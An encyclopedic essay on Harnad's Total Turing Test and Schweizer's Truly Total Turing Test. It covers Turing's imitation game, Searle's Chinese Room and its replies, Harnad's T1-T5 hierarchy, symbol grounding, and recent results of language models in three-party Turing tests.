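# The Total Turing Test and the Truly Total Turing Test

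## The text-only Turing Test and Searle's objection to it

The Total Turing Test and the Truly Total Turing Test are proposals for deciding whether a machine has a mind. Both build on the test that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed the Total Turing Test in 1989. It requires a robot that can do everything people can do, in words and in the physical world, so well that nobody can tell it from a person. The philosopher Paul Schweizer thought this test was still too weak. His Truly Total Turing Test, published in 1998, asks whether such robots could have developed a language and an intelligent culture on their own.

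Both proposals specify how much a machine must do before we have good reason to credit it with a mind. Turing himself required conversation. Harnad calls the machine being tested the candidate and numbers the levels of testing, calling the text-only Turing Test T2 and the Total Turing Test T3. The best-known argument that T2 is too weak comes from the philosopher John Searle, and Harnad built T3 largely in response to it.

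### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game for a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, questions the other two, and must decide from their typed answers which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

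Later in the same paper a man takes over the woman's part, and from then on it is unclear whom the machine has to impersonate. Saygin, Cicekli and Akman, in *Turing Test* (2000), think the odd arrangement allows a fair comparison of how well the man and the machine pretend, because both are pretending to be something they are not. Most later writers have dropped gender from the test. In the standard form, a judge converses with a person and a machine and must say which is the person.

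Turing had the players type their answers because he wanted a "fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual capacities, and he saw little point in dressing up a thinking machine in artificial flesh. The players may boast of their strength or their looks, but the interrogator cannot ask for a demonstration. The interrogator can otherwise ask about almost anything. Turing's examples include requests for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The answer to the sum arrives after thirty seconds and is wrong, as a person's might be.

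Turing predicted in his paper that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would identify the computer correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning. Many people have since mistaken this forecast for the test's pass mark. *The Turing Test*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the length of the conversation and the success rate are both adjustable. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing never set a duration, and in 1952 he expected success at the unrestricted game to take at least another hundred years.

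### Definition, evidence and other minds

Passing the Turing Test could count as thinking by definition, if thinking is nothing more than behaving in that way, or it could only be evidence of thinking. A single conceivable machine that passes without a mind would refute the definition. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described such a machine, which looks up its replies in a vast table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation. The evidential reading can survive this example, just as smoke is still evidence of fire even though smoke machines exist. A reason to think that real candidates are likely to be mindless in this way would weaken it, but some theorists argue that no lookup table of the required size could exist in the actual world.

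Turing's text favours the second reading. He allowed that an intelligent machine might do badly in the game, so passing is not necessary for thinking, and in 1952 he said that he did not want to define the word. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a pass as a sufficient condition for thinking, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it only as good grounds for supposing that intelligence is present. The weaker claim is safer, because Block's table is as much a problem for a sufficient condition as it is for a definition.

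The Turing Test relies on behaviour because of the other-minds problem. Only the being that has an experience has direct access to it, so nobody can check by inspection that anyone else has a mind. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had objected that a thinking machine would have to write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that if this demand is taken to its limit, one can be sure that a machine thinks only by being the machine, and that the same is true of other people. With people, we follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks", and Turing asked for the machine to get the same treatment. He also compared the game to an oral examination, which tests whether a student has understood something or merely learnt it by rote. Harnad writes in *Other bodies, Other minds* (1991) that in practice we all use some form of Turing Test on one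 another.

### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant received a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying. The program could answer that he had not eaten the hamburger, though the story did not include this fact.

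Searle imagines carrying out the program by hand. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass in a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching it to the first by the shapes of the characters. A third batch comes with further rules that tell him which characters to hand back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, the rules a program, and the characters he hands back answers. In time he gets so quick, and the rules so good, that no one outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still does not understand any Chinese. When they ask him about stories in English, his answers are equally good, and he understands both the stories and the questions.

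The argument has a simple form:

1. If strong AI is right, running the right program is enough for understanding, whatever does the running.
2. Searle, in the room, runs the program.
3. Searle does not understand Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding.

Searle's argument depends mostly on the generality of the first premise. A defender of strong AI cannot object that a man with paper is the wrong sort of hardware, because hardware is irrelevant according to strong AI. Searle says the man lacks intentionality, which he defines as the feature of certain mental states by which they are about things in the world. The man knows that the English word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, but the Chinese characters mean nothing to him.

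Searle objects to the claim that running the right program is enough for thinking, and therefore to the Turing Test. The man in the room passes the test in Chinese without understanding the language. *Minds, Machines and Searle* (Harnad, 1989) lists the belief that passing the Turing Test is decisive among those Searle was attacking. Searle does not object to the idea that machines can think, since he thinks that people are machines and that an artefact with the causal powers of a brain could think.

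### The systems reply and the robot reply

The most common answer, which Searle heard at Berkeley, is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds by having the man memorise the rules and the characters, do every step in his head and work outdoors. The whole system is now inside the man, and he still understands no Chinese.

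Searle's objection did not persuade the computer scientist John McCarthy. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde does not understand Chinese, but Jekyll may if certain other conditions for understanding hold. One body would then contain two parties, as in Stevenson's story.

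Searle anticipated this reply. He says the English-speaking subsystem knows that the story is about restaurants, whereas the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. But this repeats the point in dispute without arguing for it. Nor does the man's failure to understand show that the process going on inside him fails to understand. Searle is more convincing when he argues that his critics also assume what they need to prove. Their only reason for positing a second party who understands Chinese is that the right answers come out, and the example was meant to test whether right answers are enough. He adds that if inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough, his stomach would count as understanding something, since it can also be described as processing information. The exchange seriously weakens the definitional reading of the test, but I would call that reading refuted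 only for someone who already shares Searle's intuition about the memorising man.

The robot reply, which Searle attributes to Yale, matters more for what came later. According to this reply, a computer would really understand if it were inside a robot, with a television camera for eyes and with arms and legs under its control, so that it could walk about, hammer nails and eat. Searle first notes that anyone who argues this way has conceded that understanding is more than symbol manipulation, since the reply adds causal relations with the outside world. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands back drive the motors, but he knows neither fact. He manipulates more symbols but understands no more than before. Harnad holds that Searle's argument does not apply to a robot with real sensors.

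Searle conceded that if a robot's behaviour were indistinguishable from a person's over a large range, we would find it rational, "indeed irresistible", to credit it with intentionality, as long as we knew nothing more about it. We would change our minds if we learned that a formal program accounted for the behaviour. So Searle accepts behaviour as evidence, but disagrees with Turing about whether knowledge of the inner workings can override it. To the objection that behaviour is all we have to go on with other people too, he replies that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they have minds, not how we know that they have them.

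### Results since 2025

For decades no program could carry on the conversation that Searle imagined. Large language models, which learn to produce text from statistical patterns in very large amounts of writing, have changed that. Jones and Bergen (2026) report the clearest results in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, having released the first of them in 2025. In each game an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at once, on a split screen, and then picked the one they thought was human. In the five-minute studies, 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays research participants, played 1,023 games. Some models received a "persona" prompt, an instruction to write as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that interrogators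 were paying attention. A later study with 205 Prolific participants used fifteen-minute games.

| Machine | Persona prompt | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | yes | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | no | 23% | 17% |
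| GPT-4o | no | 21% | not tested |

In this design, a machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance at finding the human. This criterion is slightly awkward because a small enough study will miss almost any difference. GPT-4.5 without the persona prompt won 32 of 76 games among the Prolific participants, which is not significantly below half, but it clearly lost among the undergraduates. The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt does not depend on this weakness, because interrogators in both groups chose it over the real person significantly more often than not.

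It is less clear what the interrogators were measuring. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, and ignorance was one of the better signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed a three-party test in Finland, but leaves open whether it would pass in other social settings. Judges' accuracy also varies with the format. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier two-party game in which over 1.5 million players chatted with one partner for two minutes and identified it correctly 68 per cent of the time.

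Whether such results count as passing is disputed. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, thinks the question is badly formed because there is no single Turing Test, only a family of tests with different rules. Much depends on the judge. A credulous judge has a friendly chat, notices nothing wrong and takes the machine to be intelligent. An incredulous judge is an expert who probes for what is missing, comparing the machine with an ideally intelligent person. In Rapaport's view, language models pass with a credulous judge but fail with an incredulous one. He lists eighteen things an incredulous judge might look for, including plans of the system's own, a model of the world and a place in a social setting, though he allows that models may already do some of what he says they cannot.

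An incredulous judge would fail many people too. Turing asked for an average interrogator, and in 1952 for a jury without expertise in machines, so the lay participants in Jones and Bergen's studies are close to what he had in mind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science maintains that no reported test has met Turing's specifications, but the most recent system it discusses is ChatGPT-4. Language models can fairly be said to have passed the standard three-party test. This does not answer Searle's objection, which assumes from the start that the machine performs perfectly. According to *RogueAI* (2026), few researchers treat such passes as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense, because fluent text is no longer a rare sign of thought.

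Harnad would not count fifteen minutes of success as a pass either. His test could last a lifetime, and the candidate must be able to remain someone's pen pal for decades without arousing suspicion. Jones and Bergen propose sessions of an hour or several hours as a next step, which is still far shorter. Harnad's main worry about T2, though, is that a mindless symbol-manipulator could pass it undetected however long it lasted, a conclusion of Searle's that he accepts.

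## What the Total Turing Test requires

Harnad addressed the weakness of T2 by requiring more of the candidate. In the Total Turing Test, as his 1991 paper defines it, the candidate must be able to do "everything that real people can do", "in the real world of objects and people", in a way that is "indistinguishable (to a person)" from how we do it. The candidate therefore has to be a robot that can recognise, identify, manipulate and describe actual things, as well as hold a conversation about them.

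### Where the test came from

In his *Discourse on the Method* of 1637, René Descartes described two tests for telling people from machines that looked like us and copied our actions as closely as possible. The first test was language. A builder might make a machine that cried out when someone touched it in a particular place, but it could not arrange words in new ways to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. The second test was breadth of action. A machine might do some things better than we do, as a clock does in keeping time, but it would fail at others, which would show that it did not act from understanding. Descartes thought reason serves us in every kind of situation, whereas a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of action, and no machine could in practice contain enough of them to handle every situation in life.

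Descartes's language test is close to T2, and his two tests together are close to T3. But Descartes was sure that every machine would fail, while Harnad treats success as an open question and a goal for engineers. Harnad's 1991 paper mentions Descartes only in connection with the mind/body problem, the question of how mental states relate to physical ones, so the likeness may be a coincidence.

Harnad developed his version of the test partly in public, on Usenet, an early network of message boards. His 1986 thread *Searle, Turing, Symbols, Categories* opened with a summary of the paper he published three years later as *Minds, Machines and Searle*. In the summary, he distinguished a "teletype" version of the Turing Test from a "robot" version. One reader, Richard Rush, replied that he had never heard of a robot version. Another, G. L. Sicherman, jokingly guessed that the robot would have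 to tie its shoelaces, drink coffee, look busy at a desk and go home to its family in the evening, which is a fair description of the test.

A third reader, Daniel Simon, complained that Harnad had not said concretely what the test looked like. Harnad gave him a first approximation on 16 October 1986. People can recognise, manipulate, sort, identify and describe the objects around them, and respond appropriately to descriptions. Harnad proposed that engineers get a robot to do all of this, then see whether people can tell it from a person. The 1989 paper includes the Total Turing Test among its topics, and the one-sentence definition followed in 1991.

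### The definition, phrase by phrase

Harnad uses "everything" to mean what people in general can do, since nobody can do everything that people can do. In AIList Digest (1986), an electronic newsletter, he wrote that the test demands only the performance of an undistinguished person whom one might know for a lifetime, not that of Newton or Bach. In a later line-by-line commentary on Turing's paper, he refers to "generic human capacities". Most of us could not beat the chess computer Deep Blue, but almost all of us can walk and run. He treats blind people and others with disabilities as special cases. A program that only plays chess fails the test when someone asks it to do anything else.

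The test compares the candidate with real people, and the candidate must not be one of them. A human clone would behave exactly like a person, but Harnad would exclude it because he wants the test to check an explanation of how people do what they do, and cloning a person doesn't provide one. Turing was willing to admit machines that their own builders could not explain. Harnad accepts such machines as artificial intelligence but not as models of human cognition. Whether builders understand their machine matters more now than when Harnad wrote, because engineers today train neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples and that their makers only partly understand. A robot run by such a network might do everything a person does, and its makers might still not know how people do it.

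The phrase about the real world excludes simulations. A simulated robot does not walk, just as a simulated aeroplane does not fly, and anyone who exchanges messages with a simulated robot is giving it T2 again. The phrase also excludes the "microworlds" of early AI research, which were simplified settings with only a few kinds of object. The real world also contains other people, so the candidate has to get along with many of them rather than with one examiner.

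In the 1986 thread, Harnad divided indistinguishability into two requirements. The formal requirement is that the candidate can do what people do. The informal requirement is that people cannot tell it from a person by how it does these things. A robot would meet the formal requirement but fail the informal one if it could carry, sort and describe whatever people put in front of it, but hesitated where no person would. Simon thought the informal requirement was unnecessary, since anything with all our abilities would already be indistinguishable from us. Harnad compared the candidate to a machine that composes music. Its designers first get it to follow the rules of composition, then find out whether people like what it writes. The rules came from people's judgments, and Harnad doubted that anyone could write down in advance everything that guides those judgments.

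### Looks, tricks and short contests

Turing distinguished physical from intellectual capacities, whereas Harnad distinguishes how the candidate looks from what it does. He treats a facial expression as something the candidate does, so the test includes it but not the shape of the face. He is unsure how to classify blushing.

Looks are harder to ignore when judges can see the candidate, because a metal body immediately shows that it is a robot. Turing avoided this problem by putting the machine in another room. Harnad argued in 1991 that the "loveable tin heroes" of *Star Wars* had made audiences less likely to judge a robot by its exterior. Yet the successful robot he described in 1986 had lived among us for several years without arousing suspicion, and its close friends were shocked to learn the truth. A visibly metal robot could not have passed unnoticed in this way. The test therefore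 has two forms, depending on whether the judges know that the candidate is a robot and try to disregard it, or do not know at all. Harnad granted that a forewarned sceptic might give the robot a harder time, but he did not think the choice critical, because the test has no fixed end and nobody should decide too quickly. This seems too relaxed, because Simon had already asked whether judges would be insufficiently sceptical of a machine that looked human, and longer observation would not obviously correct that bias.

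Fooling judges with tricks does not count as passing either. Harnad (1992), in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, dismissed the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which judges conversed with computer programs, as "trivial from a scientific standpoint". The aim is to build something that really has our capacities, so that no judge could tell it from a person in a lifetime. He compares a candidate that falls short to a plane that can only fall, jump or taxi along the ground. He calls percentages of fooled judges, such as those in Jones and Bergen's studies, "numerology".

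Nobody can try every judge, or wait a lifetime before drawing any conclusion, so the lifetime is best understood as describing the capacity the candidate must have. Evidence of this capacity can only accumulate, and Harnad said in 1986 that the test can probably be confirmed only by degree, like any other empirical conjecture. He could therefore call several years without suspicion a pretty good outcome and still require a lifetime's capacity.

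### An example: "hamburger"

The word "hamburger", from Searle's restaurant story, illustrates the difference between T2 and T3. A competent speaker connects the word with other words, with things they see and with things they do. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished these connections in the 1950s, and Hilary Putnam used the distinction in 1981 to argue that a machine that can only converse does not refer to anything. Language entry rules take a speaker from perception to words, as when someone sees a hamburger and says "That's a hamburger." Language exit rules take a speaker from words to actions other than speaking, as when someone hears "Pass me the hamburger" and passes it. Speakers also move from words to other words, as when someone goes from "It's a hamburger" to "Then it probably has meat in it."

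To show mastery of the entry rules, a T3 candidate must be able to walk into a kitchen, pick out the hamburger from among a cheese sandwich, a meatball and a rubber toy, and say what a person would say about it. It must be able to do this even when the hamburger is burnt, half-eaten or still in its wrapper. To show mastery of the exit rules, it must act on what it hears. If someone says, "Give her the one without onions, and leave mine alone," the candidate has to lift the buns and look, pick up the right hamburger without crushing it, hand it to the right person and keep away from the other one. Many ordinary requests call for both sets of rules. When asked, "See if there are any hamburgers left and tell me," the candidate must act on the words and then put what it perceives into words. Harnad similarly asks whether a machine could go and look whether the moon is visible tonight, or dig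 up truffles and then explain how it did so.

A text-only candidate can show only that it responds to words with words. It can give a recipe, explain how a hamburger differs from a meatball and, like Schank's program, work out from a story whether a customer ate his hamburger. None of this shows that it would recognise a hamburger if it saw one. In Harnad's 1992 example, a birthday letter arrives with a flower enclosed. A pen-pal that is only a computer could not tell that the flower was there, or what colour it was, unless the letter said so. T2 does not test for these abilities, but Harnad suspects that a machine would need them to keep up a written conversation for a lifetime.

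Many current language models accept photographs, so they can name the hamburger in a picture. By Harnad's account, such a system goes beyond a strictly text-only test and is no longer just a computer, since it also has sensors of a sort. It has part of what the entry rules require, but it cannot find the hamburger on a crowded table and hand it to a friend. In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad says that ChatGPT's words cannot mean anything to ChatGPT as long as it works only with words. A language model that was also an autonomous robot, able to learn to recognise and handle the things its basic words stand for, "would have a shot at it", provided its abilities could grow to somewhere near the level of T3.

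The definition says the candidate must do "everything" people do, which, taken literally, includes eating. Glenn Reid raised a similar point in the 1986 thread. He wrote that monsters in films always give themselves away because they do not sleep or because they drink motor oil. Harnad replied that the test is supposed to show whether the candidate has a mind, not whether it is human, and that we must consult our intuitions about which differences are relevant. Presumably, then, a robot that runs on electricity instead of food can still pass. The reply is sensible, but it means that someone has to decide what matters to having a mind before the test can begin, and the definition gives no rule for deciding this.

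### The hierarchy of tests

*Does Mind Piggyback on Robotic and Symbolic Capacity?* (Harnad, 1994) uses the labels t1, T2 and T3. *Minds, Machines and Turing* (Harnad, 2001) gives the fullest account of the scale, which runs from t1 to T5. The first level is t1 rather than T1 because the small "t" stands for "toy": a model of only one human ability does not qualify as a candidate for a Turing Test. Harnad wrote in 2001 that all attempts to model the mind were still toys.

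| Level | What the candidate must match | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| t1 (toy models) | A fragment of human ability, such as playing chess | All other abilities |
| T2 | Everything people can do by exchanging written messages | It need not see, move or handle anything |
| T3 | Everything people can do in words and in the physical world | Its insides, which may be silicon chips instead of brain tissue |
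| T4 | All of T3, and the internal workings of brain and body, so that surgeons could swap its parts with ours | Its materials, which may be synthetic |
| T5 | Every physical property, down to the last molecule | Only its origin, since someone built it |

In 1991 Harnad had only one level above T3. He called it TTTT, and it covered both neurons and molecules. The later scale splits that level in two and moves the molecules to T5.

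Harnad takes T3 as the target because he thinks the levels below it require too little and the levels above it require too much. A toy model reproduces only a small part of human ability, and there are far more ways to reproduce a part than the whole. T2 tests only the use of words, and Harnad thinks it is the only level that Searle's Chinese Room can refute.

Harnad begins his case against T4 and T5 by noting that we credit one another with minds without ever scanning one another's brains. He says some details of the brain must be essential to having a mind and others irrelevant, but we cannot tell which are which from the brain alone. He imagines a patient who seems brain-dead except for activity in one small region. A doctor could take this activity as a sign of consciousness only if earlier patients with the same sign had woken up and repeated what people had said at their bedsides. Facts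 about the brain become evidence of a mind through their connection with what people do. Neuroscience may therefore help engineers build a T3 robot, but they must use T3 to judge whether they have succeeded.

Harnad also asks us to imagine learning that nine friends we have known for forty years are all man-made. Three match people only at T3, three also match at T4 and three at T5. He expects everyone to agree that we could not safely deprive any of them of their civil rights, and concludes that differences above T3 matter very little to whether something has a mind. This argument is weaker than the one about the patient, because most of us would protect a friend who had even a modest chance of having a mind. Harnad notes in a footnote that we would hesitate to switch off a lifelong pen-pal who turned out to be just a computer, and that wrongly denying a mind and wrongly attributing one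 are not equally bad. If the same reluctance protects a T2 candidate, it cannot show that T3 is the right place to stop. He is more cautious about T4 in the 1992 paper, where he leaves open whether engineers might find several ways to pass T3 and then need T4 to pick out the one with a mind, though he guesses that they will not.

Harnad's T4 is easy to confuse with Schweizer's test, partly because Schweizer (2012), in *The Externalist Foundations of a Truly Total Turing Test*, calls the text-only test 2T, Harnad's test 3T and his own test 4T. Harnad's T4 is about the inside of a single candidate. Schweizer (1998), in *The Truly Total Turing Test*, starts from Harnad's combination of linguistic and robotic behaviour and adds a requirement about what the candidate's kind could create together, which is not on Harnad's scale. A robot full of silicon chips would fail T4, but its kind might still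 pass the Truly Total Turing Test.

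## Harnad's reasons for testing robots as well as conversation

Harnad supports T3 with the Chinese Room argument and with four others, based on how people judge one another, scientific method, evolution, and how words come to stand for things. The last two assume that language depends on the body, and language models have made that assumption much harder to defend in its original form.

### Parity

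The parity argument starts from the other-minds problem. Harnad gave it in 1991, and its steps are roughly these:

1. Our only basis for judging that other people have minds is that they behave as we do.
2. This behaviour includes recognising, handling and describing things, as well as conversing.
3. We have no good reason to hold a machine to a stricter standard than we hold one another.
4. So a robot that does everything people do, indistinguishably from them, deserves the same benefit of the doubt.

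Someone might reject the third premise and demand that the robot also work internally the way we do. Harnad replied in 1986 that nobody has any idea how our own minds work. If we could tell by intuition, he argued, engineers would have used that knowledge to build successful candidates long ago. Performance is therefore the only non-arbitrary basis we have for telling robots from people.

The first premise is more doubtful. Daniel Simon argued in the same thread that we don't test one another at all, but accept by convention that human beings are intelligent. We would call a robot unintelligent if it behaved like a sleeping or catatonic person, yet we blame the person's condition and still credit the person with a mind. Harnad called this an "artful dodge" and asked whether animals accept such conventions about one another. Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, objected that in everyday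 life we say a dog wants to go out because of a few things it does, without checking whether it can do everything else.

Simon and Hauser are probably right about how we usually attribute minds to others, but the premise is more plausible as a claim about what justifies those attributions. If asked why we think a friend has a mind, we would point to what she can do, and a sleeping friend can still do those things when she wakes up. Even then, the argument supports only half of what Harnad wants. It gives us a reason to attribute a mind to a robot that passes T3, but hardly any reason not to attribute one to a machine that passes only T2. Harnad grants that T2 alone may be enough to convince us, just as letters from a pen-pal we have never seen would.

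### Convergence

Harnad's second argument is that T3 gives us the best chance of finding the mechanism that actually produces a mind. Scientific theories are underdetermined, meaning that several theories or mechanisms fit the same data. The more data a theory has to fit, the fewer rivals it has. A model of one human ability has to fit very little data. Harnad compares it to a law of motion that covers only some motions of some objects. One could invent endless laws of this kind, and most of them could never be developed into the true one. A model of everything people can do has to fit all the behavioural data, so T3 leaves us with no more rival theories than any mature science has.

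Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 mechanisms might explain human ability, and that each new task eliminates half of those left. After *k* tasks, 1,000 × (1/2)^*k* mechanisms remain. One task leaves 500, five leave about 31, and ten leave about one.

The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, so that a mechanism that has passed nine of them is no more likely than before to pass the tenth. But real abilities overlap. A machine that can explain a recipe can probably summarise a story too, so adding the second task rules out few more mechanisms. If the first task eliminates half the mechanisms and each of the next nine eliminates only 5 per cent of the remainder, ten tasks leave about 315 mechanisms instead of one.

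Robotic tasks are useful, then, to the extent that success in conversation does not predict success at them. This is awkward for Harnad, because his next two arguments are meant to show that verbal ability depends on bodily ability. If every mechanism that could converse could also handle objects, adding robotic tasks to the test would not rule out any candidates.

The starting figure of 1,000 is also generous to Harnad. He speaks of an infinity of wrong toy laws, and halving an infinite number ten times leaves an infinite number. He needs another way to choose among those that remain, and in 1991 he adds the usual one, that a model should be no more complicated than necessary. With that addition the argument is good, and it is the only one of the four that explains why the test should be total. A theory of the mind that covers only conversation, and not the rest of what people do, is like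 a physics that covers only some objects. Whether any amount of behaviour is evidence of a mind is a separate question, on which Hauser accuses Harnad of contradicting himself.

### Evolution

Third, Harnad points out that many species act in the world without language, but he knows of none that has language without being able to act. He concludes that robotic capacities seem to come before linguistic ones and probably support them.

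Harnad is right to put this cautiously. We know of only one species with human-like language, so the second premise rests on a single case. Animals also have to act to stay alive, whether or not they talk. No species talks without breathing, yet nobody concludes that a machine must breathe before it can talk. The order in which the two capacities evolved is evidence only if acting contributes to talking.

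Harnad thinks T2 is based on the false assumption that engineers can separate language from everything else people do. He doubts that even chess-playing is independent of seeing, handling things and reasoning. Michael Maxwell, who worked on language software at Boeing, replied in the 1986 thread that he knew of plenty of evidence that the mind has separate parts. His group had a program that covered a large portion of English grammar but contained nothing about meaning, so it could parse "Jabberwocky" without detecting that the poem was nonsense. People with aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain damage, often lose one part of their speech or comprehension and keep the others.

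By Harnad's standards, Maxwell's program was a toy. The aphasia evidence is more serious but not decisive, because an ability that an injury can remove while leaving others intact may still have needed those others to develop. Frank Adams, another participant, thought the question unimportant for engineers. He regarded connecting symbols to external events as essentially a solved problem, since digital audio recording worked well, and he expected that a program that passed T2 could be extended to the robot version with comparatively little work. This now looks too optimistic, because fluent language models have since arrived without robots of comparable everyday skill.

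### Symbol grounding

Imagine trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, without knowing a word of the language. Every definition leads to more words you don't know, and their definitions lead to others, until you are back where you started. You could go round for ever without learning what a single word stands for. In 1990 Harnad called the difficulty of escaping from this circle the symbol grounding problem, and he draws the following argument from it:

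1. A definition explains a word only to someone who already knows what the words in the definition stand for.
2. Those words have definitions of their own, and in any finite dictionary the chain eventually loops back on itself.
3. So a speaker must connect some words to things by a means other than definition.
4. That means is learning, through the senses and through action, to recognise kinds of things and deal with them.
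5. So a candidate needs robotic capacity if its words are to stand for things.

Harnad's account of the fourth step comes from a chapter he published in 1987. The learner starts with an internal copy of what reaches the senses. This copy preserves the shape of the input and lets the learner judge how alike two things are. The learner then uses examples and counterexamples to develop a filter for the features that distinguish members of a category from the things most easily confused with them. It attaches a name to whatever passes the filter. These names are the system's elementary symbols, which the learner can combine to describe things it has never met.

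Harnad's *Language writ large* (2025) illustrates the process with a castaway on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some edible and some toxic. The castaway eats them, feels better or worse, and gradually learns which features distinguish the edible ones. These features have to work only for the mushrooms met so far, and a new kind may force a correction. If a second castaway arrives, the first can tell her that the edible mushrooms have grey caps and no ring on the stem, so she doesn't have to learn by trial and error. But this works only if she already knows what "grey", "cap" and "ring" stand for. Harnad calls the first castaway's method direct sensorimotor grounding and the second's indirect verbal grounding. People learn words such as "democracy" largely by the indirect method. Words such as "if" don't stand for anything, so they need no grounding.

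Harnad and his colleagues have also estimated how many words would need direct grounding if definitions supplied all the others. They represented a dictionary as a network, with a point for every noun, verb and adjective and an arrow from each word in a definition to the word being defined. They looked for the smallest set of words whose removal leaves no loops in the network, because anyone who knows those words can learn all the rest from definitions. For example, if a dictionary defines "big" as "large" and "large" as "big", knowing either word breaks the loop. In real dictionaries the smallest such set has about 1,000 words, and many different sets of that size would work. The words deepest in the network tend slightly to be more frequent and to be learned earlier by children.

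Harnad thinks children learn many categories before they can name them and ground far more than these 1,000 words, rather than getting all the rest from a dictionary. Even so, the grounding argument supports a weaker test than T3. Helen Keller could neither see nor hear, and by Harnad's own account touch and movement gave her all the sensorimotor capacity she needed to ground a language. Grounding is a reason to give the candidate some sort of body, but Harnad needs the convergence argument to justify requiring it to do everything people do.

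### Hauser's dilemma

In 1991 Harnad wrote that there were strong reasons to doubt that a machine could pass T2 unless it could also pass T3. The machine might not use its bodily capacities during T2, but it might need them in latent form to converse at all. Hauser restates this as the causal conjecture that the sensorimotor capacities tested by T3 are necessary for the linguistic capacities tested by T2. He argues that the conjecture cannot help Harnad whether it is true or false.

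If a candidate needs bodily capacities to pass T2, then passing that text-only test already proves that it has them, and T3 is unnecessary. Descartes traced both language and action to reason, and in practice he relied mostly on his language test.

If the conjecture is false, a machine could have complete command of language without any bodily capacity. Its failure at robotic tasks would then not be evidence about its language, and T3 would not be a valid test of linguistic ability.

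Both halves of the dilemma can be answered. The first half depends on a completed T2, and nobody can spend a lifetime exchanging letters with every candidate. If the conjecture is true, asking the candidate to fetch a hamburger might settle in a minute a question that years of correspondence would leave open. T3 could therefore be redundant in principle but still very useful in practice. The second half matters only if T3 is meant to test language. Harnad wants to test for a mind, and the parity and convergence arguments are reasons to include bodily abilities whether or not language depends on them. The dilemma does succeed against the narrower claim that language's dependence on the body is itself a reason to replace T2 with T3.

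Hauser also suggests that Harnad could reply that a machine without a body might produce all the right words without understanding them. Grounding would then be necessary for understanding, though not for verbal performance, and T3 would test for something that T2 cannot detect. Hauser answers that Harnad's case would then depend entirely on the Chinese Room, which is supposed to show that producing the right words does not require understanding them.

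The dictionary argument is stronger than this suggests, because it doesn't depend on intuitions about Searle's Chinese room. A text-only machine can't pick out the things its words stand for, and anyone can test for that ability by showing a machine a hamburger and a rubber toy and asking which is the hamburger.

As a claim about performance, the conjecture made a risky prediction, that no machine without bodily capacities could keep up a conversation. The reply turns it into a claim about understanding, which predicts nothing about what such a machine will write, so no transcript could count against it. The reply also assumes that understanding a word includes being able to find the thing it stands for, which a critic may not accept. Harnad's position is harder to defend because he holds that understanding is felt as well as grounded, and, as Hauser points out, private experience does not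 connect words to things either.

### Language models and the conjecture

In 1991 Harnad found it hard to imagine a candidate chatting coherently about the world "till doomsday" if all it knew of the world was hearsay. A language model trained only on text has only hearsay. The best model in the studies by Jones and Bergen had no body, yet it passed for a person.

A few minutes of conversation falls far short of a test with no time limit, but Harnad does not use this to dismiss the models. *Language writ large*, an edited dialogue with ChatGPT-4, begins by admitting that none of us can honestly claim not to be surprised by what the system can do. Harnad holds that it understands nothing and that we don't know how it does so well.

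Harnad compares a language model to a dictionary. The words in a dictionary mean nothing to the dictionary itself, but they are useful to readers because both they and the people who wrote the definitions have grounded their words in the world. He says a language model's words are likewise "parasitic" on the grounding of the people who wrote its training texts. A castaway can learn from a model's description which mushrooms are safe, but the model cannot use the same description to ground its own words, because it has no grounded words to start from.

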